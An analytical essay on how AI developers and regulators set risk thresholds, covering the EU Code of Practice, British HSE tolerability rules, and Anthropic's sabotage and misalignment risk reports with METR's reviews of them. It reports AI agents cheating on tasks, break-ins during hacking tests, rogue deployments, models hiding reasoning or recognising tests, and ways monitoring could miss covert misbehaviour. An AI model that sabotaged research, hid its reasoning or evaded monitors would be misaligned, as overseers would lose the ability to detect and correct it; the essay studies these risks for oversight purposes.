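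The rule also treats true rates of 51% and 90% as equally harmful, and it leaves out the option of testing further before deciding. Someone also has to choose R. A developer that counts only its own losses will set R too low, because it bears much of the loss from a needless restriction while other people bear most of the harm from an attack.

A model usually poses several risks, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks mostly judge them one at a time. If each of ten independent risks has a 2% chance of being over its limit, each one is below the 4.8% cut-off, but there is an 18% chance that at least one is over its limit.

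### The safety margin in the EU Code

The European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to use a safety margin. Under its Measure 4.1, a company must set measurable tiers for the main risks, defined at least partly by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that its model has not reached. When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, its margin must take account of:

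- changes in the sources of risk, such as abilities the model gains after the assessment
- errors in the assessment, such as weak elicitation, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past
- safeguards that fail, for example because someone gets around them or switches them off.

The ten-point margin in the example would not be enough because it covers only weak elicitation. The Code gives no figures and does not explain how to combine the allowances. If the developer allowed another 5 points for later improvements, adding the two would give 15 points. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give about 11, but that method suits independent errors, and these may not be independent because better agent software could cause both.

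Measure 4.2 puts the burden of proof on the company, which may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or may soon become so, it must act before going ahead, for instance by restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and assessing the risks again. A company that searches for qualified outside evaluators and finds none must count their absence as extra uncertainty. But the company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so how much it has to prove depends on those criteria.

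The Code relaxes some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must not raise materially different risk scenarios or differ from the reference in any known way that is likely to materially increase the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error", although the company may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.

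Some allowance for error is necessary, because even an identical copy of the reference model would score higher on about half of all benchmarks by chance. On ten independent benchmarks, the chance that it would score higher on none is only about 1 in 1,000. But a company with small, noisy tests could dismiss a real increase as chance. To prevent this, the Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error. If two models score the same and the standard error of the difference is 3 points, the new model could still be about 6 points more capable. The company therefore has to decide how large a difference would matter and show that the true difference is probably smaller.

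European transport regulators use a similar principle: a new system may add no more risk than the best existing ones. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk can grow without anyone noticing. If each of five successive models is 3 points more capable than the last, the total gain is 15 points, though no single step looks large. The Code limits this drift by requiring a reference model to have gone through the full assessment. However, a model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as a reference without that assessment, provided the company knows the model well and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

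### Tolerable risk in British safety regulation

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Britain, explains its approach in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). Its framework, first developed for nuclear power stations, divides risks into three regions. HSE rules out activities with unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, with rare exceptions. Broadly acceptable risks are like those that people ignore in daily life. Tolerable risks lie in between. People put up with them for the sake of some benefit, on the understanding that those responsible assess them properly, review them and keep them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

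HSE suggests limiting a person's yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and it treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For disasters, it suggests that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single major industrial site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based the disaster limit on a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risks just tolerable after improvements. It describes all these figures as guidelines.

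A company whose risk is below the upper limit must still reduce it to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces this test to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. A company must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. The company bears the burden of proof and cannot meet it by showing only that the costs exceed the benefits. The larger the risk, the greater the disproportion must be.

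HSE's method for assessing a risk depends on how uncertain the likelihood and consequences are. When it can estimate both, it uses ordinary risk assessment. If the likelihood is very uncertain, it concentrates on the consequences and may assume that the event will happen. If the consequences are uncertain, it works from credible scenarios, for example by assuming that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer.

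HSE applies the precautionary principle only when evidence or a plausible causal explanation gives good reason to think serious harm might occur, and when the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary assessment. AI-assisted cyberattacks would easily meet the first condition, since hacking already causes serious harm and tests show that models can do some of the work.

### Severe risks that are hard to estimate

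OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths in one incident, is close to HSE's definition of a disaster, but HSE also sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. If OpenAI adopted that limit and 20 groups a year tried to use a model for such an attack, each attempt could have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Showing this directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 independent trials in which no attack succeeded. HSE warns that its limit may not suit even a burst dam, so it is a doubtful guide for a model that millions of people use.

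The ALARP test is hard to apply when nobody knows how severe the harm would be. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and halves a yearly 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster. If the disaster would kill 50 people, the safeguard costs $1 billion for each death it prevents on average. If it would kill 50,000, the figure is $1 million. A developer could reasonably call the first cost grossly disproportionate but not the second, and it may not know how many people the disaster would kill.

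Feakins and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model that could cause an existential catastrophe. The severity seems infinite, so even a negligible chance makes the risk seem infinite too. They suggest ALARP as a solution, because it would let a developer release the model once the cost of further precautions was grossly disproportionate to their benefit. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the test would require every measure that lowered the chance at all, including not building the model. ALARP helps only if someone first puts a finite value on the catastrophe or decides that sufficiently small chances do not count. HSE's own framework could also justify rejecting such a risk outright, since HSE believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are.

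Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for decisions this uncertain. One alternative they describe is robust decision making, which planners use for climate risks. The planners test each option against many possible futures and judge it by several measures of success, so they don't rely on a single estimate of P. The method remains largely untried for frontier AI.

### How AI companies decide

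In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. They protect against theft of the model and its use in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the capability threshold that requires these safeguards. It had clearly ruled this out for its earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards.

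This resembles the upper-end rule, with the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's decision to tighten security for Astra in August 2026 followed the same reasoning. Anthropic's later, tentative judgement that Fable 5.1 was below the company's next biological threshold looks more like a best estimate. A company may find precaution easier when it can still release the model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

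Companies' written policies rarely reveal which rule they follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have received 54% overall.

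All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored below 10%. Meta scored highest, at 22%. No company stated a tolerance that combined the probability of harm with its severity. xAI, for instance, gave a severity figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Google declined to set acceptance criteria for its misalignment thresholds, which it described as exploratory.

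Many of the thresholds are too vague for any of the four rules to apply. A developer can compare an interval with 50%, but not with "meaningful uplift", a typical phrase in these documents. No company set a clear numerical standard for its safeguards either, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them. Stelling and colleagues also found that Anthropic and OpenAI could judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, which creates another moving baseline.

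The scores measure what companies promise in writing, not whether the promises are good or kept. Scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that the researchers had assessed.

### What precaution costs

Strict rules also hold back models that are safe enough. Suppose the developer in the example uses both the upper end and the ten-point margin, and its standard error is 5.9 points. The model then has to score below about 28% to pass a limit of 50%, so a model with a true rate of 30% would fail more often than not.

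Such failures delay useful work, including work that reduces risk, such as defenders' use of a hacking model to find and repair flaws. HSE warns that basing decisions on worst cases can lead to systematic overestimates of risk, public alarm and disproportionate spending on safety. It also notes that reducing one risk may increase another, as when a ban on one solvent leads factories to use a more hazardous one. Similarly, people who can't use a restricted model may turn to a freely downloadable one with weaker safeguards.

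Precaution can still be reasonable despite these losses. A mass-casualty attack is irreversible, unlike a delay, which is a good reason to set R well above 1. The developer can also look for less damaging precautions. Suppose that limiting a model to vetted users causes a fifth of the losses that withholding it would and prevents half of the harm. Wrongly clearing the model would then do 50 times as much avoidable damage as wrongly limiting it, instead of 20 times, so the cut-off would fall from 4.8% to about 2%. The developer should then limit access even if the model's tasks are independent, because the 2.3% chance of exceeding the threshold is above the new cut-off.

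A precautionary rule is hardest to defend when no evidence could ever meet it. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that testing can never establish an upper bound on a model's ability, a rule that requires one is a permanent ban and gives developers no reason to improve their tests. HSE, by contrast, will relax controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is much less dangerous than people thought. It does not treat an absence of evidence of risk as evidence of safety, but it accepts that a persistent absence, despite thorough efforts to find a risk, "may be indicative". A developer or regulator could apply the same principle to AI by stating, when it imposes a restriction, which results would be enough to lift it.

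## Published risk reports and the outside reviews of them

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published reports on the risk that its models will cause serious harm by acting on their own against human interests. METR has reviewed several of them, sometimes using nonpublic evidence. It has usually accepted Anthropic's rating of this risk but disputed some of the reasons for it.

### The pilot report of October 2025

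The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, was a practice exercise. Anthropic's policy required an argument of this kind only for models above a capability threshold that none had yet reached, and the company knew of no other frontier developer that had published one. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not fully negligible". By sabotage they mean misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because it describes the level of risk without arguing that it was below a limit fixed in advance.

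The conclusion depended on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work; it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or actions on complex tasks, even when told to; and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were consistent across conversations. Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" about the model's goals and its inability to carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think these general points were enough, so they also assessed nine specific pathways to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models.

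In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the report's conclusion and its claim about complex tasks, but only "mostly" with its other two claims. METR still had twelve issues with the final version of the report, three of which it considered significant but not serious enough to change the conclusion.

One issue METR raised concerned hidden goals. Anthropic had argued that a model with such goals would have to work out how to conceal them without writing any of its plan down, and that this was very unlikely. METR replied that the model might not need a plan, because training could have taught it to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning. The same habit could let a model recognise a test without mentioning it, so METR also thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could trust its alignment assessment, the set of tests for misaligned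 behaviour. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or training data. METR noted that current models might conceivably manage such sabotage if the company took no precautions.

METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because of experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4. A model that can't carry out complex sabotage is fairly safe even if its goals are bad, so doubts about its goals had little effect on the conclusion. Those doubts would matter much more for a more capable model.

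METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. A model penalised for this might stop writing about misbehaviour but continue to misbehave. Anthropic first answered that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR had also wanted to check Anthropic's answers against what employees believed, but it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published.

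Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with METR's review and with another by an internal team. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the remaining disagreements, but they preferred to publish without waiting for consensus. They reported that the reviews had contributed to changes in training meant to make the models' written reasoning more faithful.

### Claude Opus 4.6

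In February 2026, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", almost the same words as before, although the model was much more capable. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, so Anthropic could no longer rely as heavily on the claim that its models fail at long tasks. The sabotage argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, starts with reasons to expect good behaviour, including experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and then turns to the alignment assessment.

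In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR again agreed with the rating but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted whether the alignment assessment would catch misbehaviour, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability.

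A developer can't have that last piece of evidence when it decides whether to release a model, and the evidence depends on the developer noticing incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that one of the four break-ins during the company's hacking tests happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered this only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The discovery doesn't contradict METR's statement, which was about public use, but it shows that an absence of known incidents can mean that nobody has found them yet.

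METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and recommends that people read its review of the earlier one. That review covers Anthropic's original argument. Someone who read only a later version would not learn which parts had needed correction.

METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's argument in the February Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

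### The argument of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model for internal use only, which it calls Model 2. Its section on "misalignment in high-stakes settings" keeps eight of the nine pathways from the pilot report and drops one about damaging leaks. As thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, Anthropic divides the risk from these pathways into three kinds:

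- misalignment that it already has reason to think exists
- unknown misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it appears across so many situations that training or tests should reveal it
- unknown misalignment that depends on context, and so might appear only in situations the tests leave out.

The risk from each kind is a product:

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

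Eight claims then fill in the argument.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe context-dependent misalignment that nobody has found | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
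| 6 | Safeguards prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The list of threats is sufficient | Yes |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone creates deliberately | Low |

Claim 1, which concerns the models' covert capabilities, matters most. A model would need these capabilities to misbehave without leaving signs that people or monitors would notice. Much of the evidence for the other claims is that Anthropic looked for severe misalignment and did not find it, which is weak evidence if the models can hide it. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. It also lists four limitations: the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, they may change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and they may have context-dependent misalignment that is more harmful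 and harder to find than it expects.

The evidence for Claim 1 comes mainly from tests of the models' ability to reason or act without being detected. thezvi points out that a model with that ability could also hide it in the tests, but still thinks the claim is probably true for now.

A different objection leads the blogger thezvi to reject Claim 6, while granting that "somewhat likely" is a weak claim. If pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has found it, Anthropic's methods have already failed once, so the third factor in the product has to describe how well the safeguards work after such a failure, not how well they usually work. The blogger also rejects Claim 7, because Anthropic drew up the list of eight pathways and then prepared an answer to each. Good answers to those eight are weak evidence about a pathway that nobody thought of.

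### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Its Fable 5.1 system card attributed this increase to the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

This change is reasonable even if Anthropic's central estimate stayed the same. In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the company's argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for overall risk, a fall in confidence in the argument from 99% to 95% triples the overall chance, from about 2 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000.

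Anthropic may also have had a simpler reason to avoid "very low". In Claim 8, it rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as low. The total risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so, as thezvi notes, "low" is already the minimum for the total.

The incidents weakened the part of the argument about detection. For thezvi, the most troubling fact was that Anthropic had not noticed models breaking into real systems until events at another company prompted it to look. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four known incidents. Anthropic then searched a much wider range of about 481 million transcripts and found all four again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

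The search found all four incidents, which is encouraging, but the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 51% to 100%, so it could be missing almost half of such incidents. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which makes them even weaker evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incident.

Readers can easily put too much weight on the exact wording of a risk rating. In its 2025 review, METR called the same risk "low" in one place and "very low" in another. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had rated alignment risk "low" while the body rated it "very low". The difference between these two ratings was the main news in the August 2026 report.

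Small changes in wording can also alter what the evidence covers. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that staff had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

### The same rating for different reasons

METR's review of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October 2026. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"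 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The disagreement affects risk estimates for later models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer and a reviewer both put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. The developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has dangerous goals, and a 1% chance that a model with such goals could act on them successfully. The reviewer puts these chances at 10% and 0.1%. If a later model could certainly act on such goals, the developer's estimate would rise to 1% and the reviewer's to 10%.

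A rating based on limited capabilities also goes out of date quickly. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review 14 weeks after the August report's coverage date, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. The time horizons METR measures have been doubling about every 19 weeks. Evidence that a model is well aligned might apply at least partly to a similar successor, but evidence that its capabilities are limited would not.

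In November, METR also reviewed the August report's conclusions about automated research in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also thought that the public report understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

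Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions about the acceleration matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stood in relation to its policy.

### One assessment of four companies

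METR has also tried to assess whole companies instead of reviewing what they write. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It concerns "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their company's knowledge or permission.

METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the study, METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for a minimal deployment but could not have made it highly robust. The evidence included 44 documented incidents of misalignment and tests in which 16% of agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. Monitors caught more than 80% of the misbehaviour in artificial scenarios.

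These figures support different parts of the conclusion. The incidents show that agents sometimes act against their instructions, but readers can't turn the count of 44 into a rate without knowing how much work the agents did and how many incidents went unnoticed. The monitors' catch rate applies to real misbehaviour only to the extent that the artificial scenarios resemble it. An agent may also cheat to finish a task without wanting to escape control, so cheating is only indirect evidence of that motive.

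METR was nonetheless more confident in this study than in its earlier ones. In its June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that its broad analysis and deep access had let it set a bound on the risk without the caveats that previous projects needed. That bound is narrow because the study left out indirect ways of undermining human control, which probably include some of the sabotage pathways in Anthropic's reports.

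METR argues that regularly assessing a company is a more promising way to judge misalignment risk than the usual practice of assessing one model at its release. Regular assessments would cover models such as Anthropic's Model 2, which may do a lot of work inside a company without ever being released publicly.

### What redaction does to a reader's uncertainty

Outside reviewers often see evidence that readers do not, and the amount has varied widely between METR's reviews of Anthropic.

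| METR's review | Evidence METR saw | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report | The full report, an internal review, written answers and interviews | Technical details of training and of differences between models |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | The full report and other internal materials | Five passages of the report |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal version of the Risk Report | Examples that bear on the quality of monitoring |
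| November 2026, AI research | Internal data and interviews over about 11 weeks | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the October 2025 case, redaction probably added little uncertainty. Anthropic (2025) said it withheld text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit, and it marked each gap in the public version. METR had read the missing text and agreed with the reasons for withholding it. It said that only two kinds of redaction mattered to its assessment, which were estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Readers therefore knew where evidence was missing, what kind it was and which claims it supported.

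The October 2026 review shows a more serious problem, which is that the evidence a company withholds can count against its own case. Some examples that Anthropic left out of its public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who judged the monitoring from the public version would therefore have been too confident in it. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving the examples out, but that doesn't change the effect on readers.

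Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither, and METR reports that the company's feedback changed none of its conclusions. But if a company can block a critical review without anyone finding out, published reviews will be more favourable on average than the full set that reviewers wrote. For its November assessments, METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

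METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but said that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than it considers ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

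This is a better reason than embarrassment, but readers still lose independent checks. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a risk is not low, and any competent reviewer who saw all the evidence would judge correctly nine times out of ten. If one reviewer agrees that the risk is low, the reader's doubt falls to about 4.5%. If a second reviewer, whose errors are independent, also agrees, it falls to about 0.5%. When only METR can see the evidence, readers can't get below 4.5%. The 0.5% figure is optimistic because reviewers of the same evidence tend to make some of the same mistakes.

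More reviewers would be especially useful in this case because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed during the assessment. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, but they can't tell whether they would have interpreted that evidence as METR did.
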